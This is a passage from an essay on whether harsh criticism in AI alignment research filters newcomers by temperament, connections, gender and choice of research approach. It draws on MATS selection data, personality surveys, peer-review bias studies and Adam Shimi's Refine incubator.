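*Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, by Zack M. Davis, who defends Achmiz, argues for a second benefit. People who attend to others' feelings have a reason not to notice errors, since pointing one out may embarrass someone, while people who are indifferent can look at the argument alone. Davis's example is Richard Feynman's blunt objection to Niels Bohr. Feynman said he was so absorbed in the physics that he forgot whom he was talking to. On this account, he didn't need courage to object, because he wasn't thinking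 about Bohr's reputation and could concentrate on the problem.

People who are indifferent to disapproval ignore correct critics as well as mistaken ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 unpopular proposals, ten are right. Critics reject half of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, which makes 86 rejections, five of them mistaken. If all 86 authors ignore their critics, the field keeps five good ideas but also spends years on 81 bad ones.

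Now suppose that the same authors examine each objection and judge correctly four times out of five whether it holds. The field keeps four of the good ideas and about 16 of the bad ones. Compared with ignoring every objection, this loses one good idea and avoids about 65 mistakes. Whether that is worth it depends on the value of one correct idea. Someone who thinks a single insight could prevent a catastrophe might prefer the stubborn authors, but judging objections more accurately would still be a better way to find that insight than being stubborn.

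Feynman's story is also about giving criticism, while the skill a newcomer needs is receiving it. Someone who is indifferent to Bohr's eminence may find it easier to spot his mistake. But when an eminent researcher rejects their own proposal, the same indifference may lead them to dismiss the rejection, which is usually some evidence against the proposal.

A good reply to this objection is that thick skin may help a researcher take in correct criticism, because hurt people often defend themselves instead of listening. The newcomer in the farewell post dismissed even some replies that engaged with the argument, and left anyway, which shows that criticism can discourage people without teaching them anything. johnswentworth's advice to newcomers not to be too attached to their plans also fits this reply, because someone who can watch a plan fail without distress can start on the next one sooner.

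But the reply applies to only some thick-skinned people. A calm person can read a contemptuous comment, find the valid objection in it and use it. A very confident person may assume that the critic has misunderstood, and an indifferent one may see no reason to reread it. All of them stay in the field, so harsh criticism doesn't select among them if it works only by driving out people who can't bear it. If calm people tend to be better researchers and overconfident people worse ones, the overall correlation between thick skin and ability could be close to zero even though calmness is valuable.

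The argument about unpopular views is also weaker support for harshness than it seems. A researcher who holds a minority view for years needs to tolerate disagreement, but polite critics provide plenty of it. Being able to tolerate contempt as well helps a researcher reach correct conclusions only if it is the same capacity as tolerating disagreement, and people who happily argue with colleagues for a decade may still leave if they are insulted.

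## How connections change the criticism a newcomer meets

How thick a skin newcomers need depends partly on whom they know. Friends in alignment research can raise the first objections to a newcomer's work in private, but a newcomer without such friends hears the same objections from strangers in a comment thread. If that difference affects who gives up, then who stays in the field depends partly on connections.

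### Private objections and public ones

A well-connected newcomer with a new idea might go through four steps:

1. The newcomer describes the idea to a researcher they know.
2. The researcher raises the obvious objections and, because they would like the idea to succeed, suggests ways around them.
3. The newcomer repairs the proposal or quietly drops it.
4. The newcomer posts whatever survived. Critics who know the newcomer's name assume that an odd passage has a sensible meaning, and ask about it.

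An unconnected newcomer starts at step four with the raw version. Suppose a connected and an unconnected newcomer both propose training ARC's reporter only on simple situations. The connected newcomer hears about the human simulator from a friend over lunch and can ask what it means. The unconnected newcomer reads "Doesn't work, human simulator" in public and has to work out what the objection means and whether the critic despises them. The friend also saves the connected newcomer hours of work, because a public answer takes much longer to write than the objection did. Nobody sees the ideas dropped at step three, so connected people can look as if they have fewer bad ones.

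Adam Shimi, who ran an incubator for new conceptual researchers, described this problem in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He wrote that even established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers got almost none. The main way to get feedback was to ask other researchers, but beginners usually didn't know any. Shimi had a reason to emphasise the problem, since he had set up his programme partly to solve it. He later wrote that other programmes had begun to address it.

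Knowing people doesn't always protect a newcomer from harsh criticism. The person who received the harsh verdict at the 2015 workshop heard it face to face, but also had encouragement from other senior people, which a stranger on a forum could not have counted on.

### Two equally able newcomers

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose Ana and Ben are equally able, and 70% of their first drafts contain a flaw that any experienced researcher would spot. If Ana's friend catches four out of five of these flaws, only 14% of her posts will contain one, compared with 70% of Ben's.

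Strangers reply harshly to half of the posts with such a flaw and to a tenth of the others, so Ben gets a harsh reply to 38% of his posts. Strangers would reply harshly to about 16% of Ana's posts, but her critics know her and give her the benefit of the doubt, which halves the figure to about 8%.

Each person hopes to post five proposals. After a harsh reply, a thin-skinned person gives up 80% of the time and a thick-skinned person 20% of the time.

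| Chance of still being there after five posts | If thin-skinned | If thick-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (connected) | 72% | 92% |
| Ben (unconnected) | 16% | 67% |

Thick skin quadruples Ben's chance of staying but raises Ana's by only about a quarter. Even with thin skin, Ana is more likely to stay than Ben is with thick skin. Most of her advantage comes from the private check, which alone would raise a thin-skinned person's chance of staying from 16% to 51%. The rest comes from her reputation.

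Harsh criticism may select strongly for thick skin among newcomers who know no one in the field, but only weakly among those who do. If so, thin-skinned researchers who stay should be unusually likely to have known someone in the field when they arrived, which a survey could check.

The example leaves out what Ana learns. After her friend has found the same kind of flaw three times, she may start finding it herself, and by the fifth post she may be the better researcher. Her access to the friend would have caused that improvement (a treatment effect), and a later comparison of the two newcomers' work would make the filter look fairer than it was.

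### Referees and selection at MATS

A commenter on Shimi's later post *What I Learned Running Refine* admired MATS and had the impression that its selection "heavily favors people who have existing work in AIS [AI safety] or existing connections". They thought this made sense, because endorsements are a useful signal unless a programme is looking for unusual ideas.

Since then MATS has become much harder to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 4.3% in summer 2025 and 5.7% in summer 2026. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and its *Frequently asked questions* states that applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is a first-person account by someone who got in without any machine-learning experience on their CV.

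Applicants with connections still tend to do better. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the summer 2026 applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. But only 250 of the 2,203 applicants named such a referee, and about three quarters of the applicants mentors ranked had not named one.

The gap also overstates the effect of the reference itself, since many people with a referee at an AI safety organisation have presumably worked or studied with that person. Among the 791 applicants for experimental work who reached the mentors, having such a referee only weakly predicted who was ranked. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, someone using this fact alone would pick the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

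A test of judgement predicted mentors' rankings somewhat better. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 of these applicants took an exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not, the scores would pick out the ranked one 63% of the time. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those graded below expectations. An applicant can do well on such a test without knowing anyone. However, MATS does not describe it as blind, and mentors could also consider the rest of the application when ranking.

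MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows the clearest advantage for people a mentor already knew. Of 23 applicants whom the mentor Neel Nanda had trained, 14 failed the central scoring stage, but eight of those 14 were still ranked. The comparison group was 892 other applicants who failed the same stage and had no special route forward, and none of them was ranked. Nanda runs a separate selection process, which probably explains how the eight got through. The numbers don't show whether he knew something from watching them work that the central score missed, or whether familiarity simply gave them a second chance.

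For its winter 2027 programme, MATS asks every applicant for two referees but contacts them only for selected candidates in the second stage. It sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, which should make their answers easier to compare. Applicants for experimental work also take standardised assessments before mentors review them.

### Employers and funders

Connections seem to matter more when people look for jobs. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* concludes that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, had become the "dominant hiring signal", ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm.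 The interviewees put little trust in ordinary academic references because, as one put it, every professor says their students are brilliant.

Known researchers can give a precise opinion only of people they have worked with. This makes their references valuable but also hard to get, because they have time to work with only a few people. An able outsider may have an excellent reference from a professor whose praise nobody in alignment knows how to interpret.

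Funders vary in how much they rely on trusted people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a full evaluation only to applicants who first win a small grant from one of its "Speculators", trusted individuals chosen by its funder, Jaan Tallinn, or by an adviser. Applying to the fund automatically requests this grant, so applicants don't need an introduction. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won one, but the share of all applicants who win one is lower, because most of those refused were never evaluated. Independent researchers also need an organisation to sponsor them. The fund gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend, though those with connections can at least ask a friend what went wrong.

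Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* requires a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and a transcript, but no references. It has no fixed number of grants. Anyone can apply to EA Funds' new fund. EA Funds argues that donors without a wide supply of applications tend to support whatever is easiest to find. It plans to publish grant figures every quarter, which could eventually show how first-time applicants fare.

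### Reviewing with and without names

Experiments in other fields have tested one part of the mechanism, that reviewers read work more charitably when they know the author's name. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports one such experiment, run at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of about 500 papers went to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions.

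Seeing the authors' names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer had a 30% chance of recommending a paper without the names, seeing a famous author would raise it to about 41%, and seeing a top company would raise it to about 47%. Reviewers who could see the names also asked to review 22% fewer papers and favoured ones from top universities and companies. A similar preference on a forum would leave unknown authors with fewer careful readers.

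*Nobel and Novice* (2022) found a larger effect with a single finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only the colleague's name or no name. With Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% with no name and 65% with the colleague's. Reviewers were therefore harsher on the paper with the unknown name than with no name, which suggests that newcomers would gain from anonymity even without famous competitors. But the experiment used only one paper, and few alignment researchers have a reputation like Smith's.

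Evidence from machine learning is more modest. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, and Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2022) compared reviews of 5,027 submissions from before and after the change. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell, but decisions changed little because many of their papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Because this was not an experiment, other changes at the conference may have influenced the scores.

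All three studies measured scores or recommendations, not how rude the reviews were, and a reviewer can reject an unknown author's paper politely. Critics who expect less of an author are probably also blunter with them, but testing this would require comparing the wording of named and anonymous reviews.

### Whether a recommendation is evidence of ability

Trusting a familiar name may be reasonable. People who have done good work before are more likely to do it again, and a colleague who has watched someone for three months knows things that a test can't reveal. If connections correlate strongly enough with ability, a filter that favours connected people may select better researchers than one that ignores connections. As with thick skin in the earlier model, the more weight the filter gives to connections, the stronger that correlation has to be.

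MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides a little evidence on this, from 86 fellows in one cohort. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. But among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing about the referee did not improve on predictions from reviewers' scores of the applications.

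Even the small difference may not reflect research ability. The rating is an average of scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* People who have already spent time at an AI safety organisation should do better on the last two whether or not they are better researchers. On the other hand, the comparison includes only admitted fellows, so if references had helped weaker people get in, the fellows with such referees should tend to get lower ratings, but they do not.

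A better test would compare connected and unconnected fellows who only just got in. If mentors set a lower bar for people with a trusted referee, the connected fellows in this comparison should do worse. If mentors are using references well, the two groups should do about equally well. Averages across all fellows can't settle this, because several very strong fellows could raise the connected group's average even if that group had faced a lower bar.

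MATS could also hide references from a randomly chosen half of its mentors until they had ranked their applicants. Judges who didn't know the fellows could then assess the finished research with the names removed, to see which half had chosen better. Past records might provide part of the answer with less work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programmes, argues that the field could evaluate them retrospectively without slowing them down.

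### Comparing anonymised proposals

One LessWrong commenter worried that if high-status researchers decide what counts as good research, others will gain status by agreeing with them. The commenter proposed competitions in which assessors would compare two anonymised alignment proposals side by side, judging which has the better answer to each possible safety problem. If the winners gained status, newcomers could earn a reputation before they knew anybody.

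If assessors compared two proposals instead of judging one at a time, an assessor who dismissed an unknown author's scheme because of the human simulator would have to check whether the rival scheme had the same weakness. If the assessors published their comparison, the losing author would also learn where the proposal fell short.

Hiding names may be difficult in a small field where people recognise each other's ideas and style. In a survey at two computer science conferences in 2021, over a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper they were supposed to judge without knowing who wrote it. A newcomer with no earlier posts would be hard to identify, but assessors might guess from the lack of familiar phrases that the person was new. Hiding names also wouldn't stop assessors who share a mistaken view of what a good proposal looks like from rewarding proposals that fit it.

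Anonymity would also leave Ana with the larger of her two advantages, because a friend would already have raised objections to her entry and Ben would have had no such help. Organisers could reduce this gap by giving every entrant one private round of objections and time to revise before judging. They could also test the whole mechanism by offering that round to a random half of a forum's newcomers and counting how many in each half post a second proposal.

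## Whether the people in the field differ in personality and background

Alignment researchers scored higher on neuroticism than the general population when the company AE Studio gave them personality questionnaires in 2024. If harsh criticism drives out thin-skinned newcomers, the researchers who remain should score lower.

### Two surveys that disagree

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The two communities overlap. Nearly all respondents found the survey through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and AE Studio donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

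Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population in neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. The alignment researchers scored slightly, but not significantly, below the norm in agreeableness. Fewer than 15% described themselves as strongly inclined to take risks. These results don't fit a field full of calm, combative people.

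The data on leaders fit the thick-skin hypothesis a little better. About 18% of the alignment sample, or some 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and many of them were extremely optimistic about life in general. Optimists probably shrug off criticism more easily, so if criticism filtered people again at each promotion, it could produce this result. But optimists may also be keener to start organisations, and running one that survives gives a person reason to be optimistic.

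A commenter quit the questionnaire partway through because it was long and had too many uninteresting questions. They expected the people who finished it to be more junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. So the respondents were mostly real alignment researchers, though not necessarily typical ones. Recruiting on the forums also misses people who stopped reading them because of the tone. That should have made the sample look calmer than the field, so it can't explain the high neuroticism.

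A larger survey of effective altruists in 2018 found, by contrast, that men were less neurotic than men of the same age in the general public, by about 0.39 standard deviations for men in their twenties and 0.37 for men in their thirties. About 1,500 people answered its personality questions. The survey didn't report alignment researchers separately, but that can't explain why its results differ from AE Studio's, because AE Studio found high neuroticism among effective altruists too.

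Differences in method probably explain some of the difference between the two surveys' results. The 2018 survey measured neuroticism with two items, "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". Its norms came from people in an online study of musical taste. AE Studio used a different questionnaire and compared averages with a sample that seems to have come entirely from Brazil, apparently without adjusting for age or sex. Men tend to score lower on neuroticism than women, and young people higher than older ones. A young and mostly male group could therefore differ from the population in either direction for reasons unrelated to alignment.

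The two questionnaires also measured agreeableness differently. In 2018, many effective altruists agreed that they were "critical, quarrelsome", though they also tended to call themselves "sympathetic, warm". The 2024 questionnaire had no item about being quarrelsome, so someone who cares deeply about others but often argues with them would have scored as agreeable. A harsh forum might favour this kind of person.

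### What an average can reveal about a filter

A group's average depends on who arrived as well as who left, so better questionnaires would not settle the question. In the earlier model, people who passed the harsh filter were 0.81 standard deviations higher in thick skin than the average newcomer. Low neuroticism is only part of thick skin, since confidence and indifference to others' opinions also protect people. If thick skin and low neuroticism correlate at 0.5, the harsh filter lowers average neuroticism by about 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows four illustrative cases, in standard deviations from the general population average.

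| Newcomers' average neuroticism | Filter | Average neuroticism of those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 above | Harsh | 0.2 above |
| 0.2 above | Ignores thick skin | 0.2 above |
| Equal | Harsh | 0.4 below |
| 0.4 below | Ignores thick skin | 0.4 below |

A survey of the people who stay can't distinguish the top two cases from each other, or the bottom two. High neuroticism among newcomers is plausible, because people who worry easily are more likely to worry about an AI catastrophe. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the subject. Years of thinking about human extinction could also make researchers more anxious.

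Academia has already filtered some newcomers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before the summer 2026 one. Many of these applicants have presumably had papers rejected, and people who found that unbearable may have left academia before they thought of applying. If applicants with doctoral-level education stay in alignment more often, they may have had thick skin before they arrived.

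The 2024 result is still mild evidence against heavy selection for thick skin. If such a filter left researchers more neurotic than the population, newcomers must have started at least 0.4 standard deviations above the population mean for neuroticism. That could be true, but it is an extra assumption that belief in the filter now requires.

AE Studio has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether people with more experience score lower on neuroticism, as they should if anxious people leave. Only about 40% of the alignment sample, or 50 people, had been in the field for two years or more. Comparing them with the other 75 would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is slightly larger than the harsh filter would produce. Lower scores among the experienced group could also mean that calmer people joined in earlier years.

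### Men and women in alignment

Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in AE Studio's alignment sample, compared with two to one among effective altruists. That imbalance means the alignment sample had only about a dozen women. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of the field, the field's true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere between five to one and sixteen to one.

Commenting on the survey, MATS reported that in winter 2023–24 it had 4.6 men for each woman among applicants, 4 among admitted fellows and 12 among mentors. By summer 2024 the ratio among applicants had fallen to 2.6. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, from May 2026, covers the next four cohorts and counts how many applicants met the standard for mentors.

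| MATS cohort | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men who cleared the bar | Women who cleared the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 377 | 126 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 597 | 228 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 484 | 205 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the bar, a difference chance could easily explain. Women had the higher rate in two cohorts and men in the other two. The ratio of men to women among applicants fell from 3.0 to 2.1 over the same period. These figures leave out many people because the summer 2026 data give a gender for only 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants.

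So selection at MATS, which was partly blind in summer 2026, doesn't seem to make the field more male. But this is weak evidence about the effect of harsh criticism, because applicants face hardly any of it there. The table also leaves out any women who never applied because a contemptuous reply on a forum put them off.

### How much an unequal intake explains

Alignment recruits from fields that already have far more men than women. *Voices of Her* (2023) found that about 18% of people who publish AI research were women, or 4.6 men for each woman, the same ratio as among MATS applicants in the winter of 2023–24. MATS puts the share of men at roughly 80% in software engineering and physics and 60% in mathematics. Even if every newcomer stayed, alignment would have many more men than women.

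A small calculation shows how much an intake of four to one would leave to explain:

1. Take 100 newcomers, 80 men and 20 women.
2. If everybody stays, women make up 20% of the field.
3. In a field with nine men for each woman, women make up 10%.
4. To get from 20% to 10%, men must be 9/4 = 2.25 times as likely to stay as women. If all 80 men stayed, about 11 of the 20 women would have to leave.

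If 20% of the people entering the field are women, the intake accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points between an even split and the observed 10%. The remaining 10 points still mean a big difference between the rates at which women and men stay. Other assumptions about the intake give very different answers.

| Men for each woman at intake | How many times as likely men must be to stay | Women who leave if no man does |
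|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 89% |
| 2.6 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 56% |
| 4.6 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0% |

Most of the people AE Studio surveyed had joined before 2024, so their ratio of nine men to one woman should be compared with the intake of earlier years. Dividing nine by the 2.1 of summer 2026 would greatly overstate how often women left, because those applicants arrived two years after the survey. If the intake in, say, 2020 had more than 4.6 men per woman, there may be little difference in how often men and women stay left to explain. The small number of women surveyed adds uncertainty. With an intake of 4.6 to one and a true ratio between five and sixteen to one, men could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.5 times as likely as women to stay.

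The ratio of men to women in AE Studio's sample appears to rise with experience, which could mean that women leave or that the share of women among newcomers has grown. When asked, AE Studio reported about five men for each woman when it split the sample at six months of experience, eight at one year and nine at longer periods. The six-month figure apparently refers to the newer people. Data on MATS's applicants show that women's share of newcomers was growing. The newest group can also have included only a few women, so its ratio is imprecise.

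For a difference in thick skin alone to explain a factor of 2.25, women would have to average about 0.9 standard deviations lower than men, which is a large gap for a personality trait. This estimate uses the earlier model with 20% of newcomers staying, where a factor of 2.25 means that 22.5% of men and 10% of women stay. It also assumes that men and women are equally able and meet the same criticism. A smaller gap would be enough if critics were also harsher to women, or if women more often left for unrelated reasons such as a better job offer.

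The field is lopsided in politics and age as well as gender. Only four of the alignment respondents in AE Studio's survey called themselves conservative, and most were under 30. Harsh replies to alignment proposals are unlikely to have caused either imbalance, and recruitment from universities and effective altruism is a much more obvious cause.

### Whether some groups take harsh criticism harder

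The best-known evidence that harsh criticism affects groups differently comes from peer review. For *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (2019), Silbiger and Stubler surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries. They counted a review comment as unprofessional if it lacked constructive criticism, attacked the author instead of the work, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence, or was mean-spirited. They told respondents to leave out comments that were only frank or harsh, so the survey is mostly about contempt.

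Of the respondents, 58% had received at least one such review, and 70% of those had received more than one. White men, men of colour, white women and women of colour were about equally likely to have had one. (The researchers grouped the few non-binary respondents with women.) But the groups described the consequences differently. Among those who had received an unprofessional review, the estimated share who said it had not made them doubt their scientific ability at all was:

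| Group | No self-doubt | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 34–47% |
| Men of colour | 30% | 20–41% |
| Women of colour and non-binary people of colour | 23% | 16–31% |
| White women and white non-binary people | 20% | 16–23% |

White men were also the most likely to report no loss of productivity. Women of colour were the most likely to say that unprofessional reviews had greatly delayed their careers, and about 20% of them chose the highest score.

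If these answers are accurate, critics who are equally rude to everyone can still discourage women and some minorities more than others, so the field loses a larger share of them. A forum moderator who checked only for equal treatment would miss this. In the model, this corresponds to groups that differ in average thick skin but face the same filter.

The survey is weak evidence of actual losses, though. Silbiger and Stubler asked people to recall reviews, sometimes from many years earlier, and judge how much they had suffered. They didn't collect publication records or follow anyone's career, so the "harm" in their title is what respondents perceived. A man who doubted himself just as much might be less willing to say so. Respondents also gave their gender and race before answering questions about reviews, which the researchers acknowledge could have nudged them towards stereotypical answers.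 Scientists who had left research were unlikely to see the invitations, which went out through social media, scientific mailing lists, colleagues, department heads and organisations that promote diversity.

Self-selection could have inflated the 58%, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer, but we can check the figure against actual reviews. For *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, Gerwing, Allen Gerwing and colleagues (2020) read 1,491 sets of reviewers' comments in ecology, evolution and behavioural medicine, and found that 12% included at least one unprofessional comment. If 12% of reviews were unprofessional and they fell on authors at random, 59% of authors would have had one after seven reviews. Most scientists with a few papers have had more than seven, so 58% isn't suspiciously high.

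Such reviews come in clusters. One early-career researcher in the sample received them at almost twice the rate of the next-highest researcher, largely because of four papers. Gerwing and colleagues removed authors' names before reading the comments, which reduced bias but kept them from comparing men with women. Their sample also included only papers that journals eventually published, and reviewers may be ruder about papers that are never published.

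### How audiences treat men and women

In economics, observers have recorded criticism as it happens instead of relying on people's memories of it. Economists interrupt speakers constantly, and their seminars can be hostile. Dupas, Modestino and colleagues (2022), in *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars*, collected data on every exchange between speaker and audience in hundreds of seminars, job talks and conference presentations. Women received more questions than men, and the questions they received were more likely to be patronising or hostile.

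The published version, *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026), extends this to thousands of talks and combines human judgement with software that analyses the audio. Within the same seminar series, audiences interrupted women more than men, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the speaker, the paper and the audience. Women also received more interruptions that were negative in content or tone, or that cut them off mid-sentence. Women in the audience engaged more when the speaker was a woman, so some of the extra attention may have been welcome.

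Results were different at one large conference, the 2022 summer meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Marginal Revolution's *Gender and tone in recorded economics presentations* (2023) quotes a study of the talks there, by Amy Handlan among others. Men and women received similar numbers of questions and interruptions, but people, including other women, were less likely to speak to women in a positive tone. Economists may behave better when they know they are being recorded, or they may have changed their habits by 2022.

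These findings seem to conflict with Silbiger and Stubler, who found that men and women were equally likely to receive unprofessional reviews. But asking people whether they have ever received such a review can hide a difference in how many they received. Reviewers also don't always know who wrote a paper, whereas a seminar audience can see and hear the speaker. Many people on LessWrong use pseudonyms, so critics often can't tell whether an author is a man or a woman, and any bias of this kind should be weaker there than in a mentor's office or at a workshop. Dupas and colleagues found unequal treatment during talks but didn't study whether the women who met hostile questions later left economics.

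### Who tries again after losing

Records of the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest, do show who came back. Pupils sit a two-hour test, and roughly the top 1,000 go on to a second round. Those in the fourth year of the most academic type of secondary school can enter again a year later whatever their score. *Do Women give up Competing more easily?* (Buser and Yuan, 2016) uses the records of all 10,004 such fourth-year pupils who entered between 2010 and 2014. Like the study of grant applicants near the funding line, it compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it.

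Narrowly missing the second round had little or no effect on whether boys entered again. Girls who narrowly missed it were less likely to enter again than girls who narrowly made it. Missing the cutoff reduced girls' likelihood of entering again by 6 to 10 percentage points more than it did boys', depending on how wide a range of scores the researchers used.

Small differences of this kind can add up to a large imbalance if people face many setbacks. Suppose that after each failure 60% of men and 50% of women try again. A group that began with four men for each woman would have about eight men for each woman after four failures in a row, and about ten after five. Few established researchers have failed five times without any success in between, so this example exaggerates the effect.

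Buser and Yuan also ran laboratory experiments to find the reason. Participants added two-digit numbers and chose before each round whether to earn a fixed sum per correct answer or compete against a random opponent. The winner earned double the fixed sum per correct answer and the loser earned nothing. Because opponents were random, one of two equally good people could win and the other lose by luck. Among those who competed in the first round and lost, men competed in an average of 2.6 of the next five rounds and women in 1.1. Winners of both sexes nearly always kept competing. The gap between men and women who lost was at least as large among the best performers, for whom competing was profitable.

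Confidence didn't explain the difference. Women began with less confidence, but after a loss men lowered their estimates of their own performance more than women did, and still kept competing. So a person with thick skin can take a loss as bad news about their ability and still want another try. Only 92 people chose to compete in the first round of the main experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a second experiment with 87 such people gave a similar result.

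Neither the pupils nor the participants were harshly criticized, so the difference between girls and boys is a response to losing. If the same is true in alignment, a gentler tone on the forums would not by itself stop women from leaving at a higher rate than men after a rejection. The Olympiad provides no evidence on whether contempt widens the difference.

Reapplying is valuable in alignment too. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of previous MATS applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Part of this gap must reflect who chooses to reapply, since people who came close have more reason to try again. MATS hasn't split the figures by gender, although it asks applicants for their gender and whether they have applied before. If it has the identities of earlier applicants, it could calculate what share of rejected men and of rejected women reapplied.

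Buser and Yuan's last experiment kept the same arithmetic task and the same kind of gamble, but a lottery decided who won. Women who lost were then no more likely than men to switch to the safe payment, so losing seems to have discouraged women more than men only when it meant that someone else had done better. A training programme that rejects nineteen applicants in twenty could truthfully tell them that luck plays a large part in its choices, and that might persuade more of the rejected women to apply again.

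## Whether the filter narrows the range of research approaches

If harsh criticism drives people out of alignment research, the approaches they would have pursued may go untried. This matters most in conceptual research, where nobody knows which approach will succeed and a field that tries only a few could miss the right one.

### Two opposite predictions

Contrarians may withstand harsh criticism best, and a field full of them should pursue many approaches with few people on each. But if critics are harshest about unfamiliar ideas, newcomers who have such ideas will get the worst replies. The people who stay will then resemble their critics, and many of them will work on the same few approaches.

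Suppose 100 newcomers arrive and 20 stay. Of the 100, 80 are split evenly among four familiar approaches, and each of the others has an approach that nobody else is pursuing.

| Who is likeliest to stay | People on the four familiar approaches | People with an approach of their own | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Contrarians | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| People whose ideas critics recognise | 19 | 1 | 5 |

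The field is the same size in every row, so it could lose much of its variety without anybody noticing a shortage of researchers. Some loss of variety is good, though, because if 19 of the 20 unfamiliar approaches fail against a human simulator, a polite critic should reject those 19 too.

Both tendencies may operate at once. Suppose strangers reply harshly to 60% of unfamiliar proposals and 20% of familiar ones, and people give up after a harsh reply as often as in the example of Ana and Ben. If half of the people with familiar approaches are thin-skinned, 62% of everyone with a familiar approach remains after five posts each. Among people with unfamiliar approaches, 53% remain if all of them are thick-skinned, but only 28% if half of them are. Thick skin among contrarians can therefore nearly offset the harsher criticism they receive, but almost all thin-skinned people with unfamiliar approaches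 leave.

The range of approaches can also narrow without anyone leaving, if newcomers switch to a familiar approach after a hostile reception. In johnswentworth's experience, most newcomers start with the same few ideas, so rejecting their first proposals removes little variety from the field. Driving newcomers away removes more if some of them would have developed an original approach years later, but nobody can observe that loss.

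### The Refine incubator

Refine, Adam Shimi's incubator for conceptual researchers, is the closest thing to a test of whether gentler treatment produces more variety. It ran for three months in 2022 at the research company Conjecture, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. In the plan Conjecture published, Shimi argued that no existing approach looked like a full solution and that the field needed many more. He blamed the shortage partly on mentorship, because newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that person's way of seeing the problem. He also thought mistaken beliefs put people off, such as the belief that they had to know all the earlier literature.

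Shimi looked for resourcefulness first, access to unusual ideas second and understanding of alignment third. He chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had deep involvement with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The programme paid them a stipend and covered their travel and housing. The plan was for two weeks of study, mostly on how science makes progress and how to think about alignment, followed by ten weeks of a repeated cycle:

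1. A participant comes up with an idea.
2. The participant and Shimi discuss its assumptions, what is interesting about it and where it fails.
3. If they see no good way to take it further, the participant writes up the idea and starts on another.
4. Otherwise, the participant pursues the questions that came out of the discussion.

Like a breaker, Shimi looked for flaws, but he was also responsible for helping the participant find the next step. He thought constant judgement was corrosive, so he planned to evaluate people during selection and after the programme, and to focus on helping them in between.

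Shimi reported the results in *What I Learned Running Refine*, a few weeks after the programme ended. Refine aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own, as Christiano, Wentworth and Hubinger have. None of the five participants had reached that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity in field-building (helping a research community grow), and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

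The participants had still published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem, but others gave negative feedback. He considered the praise especially strong evidence because of what he called the "base negativity of the field".

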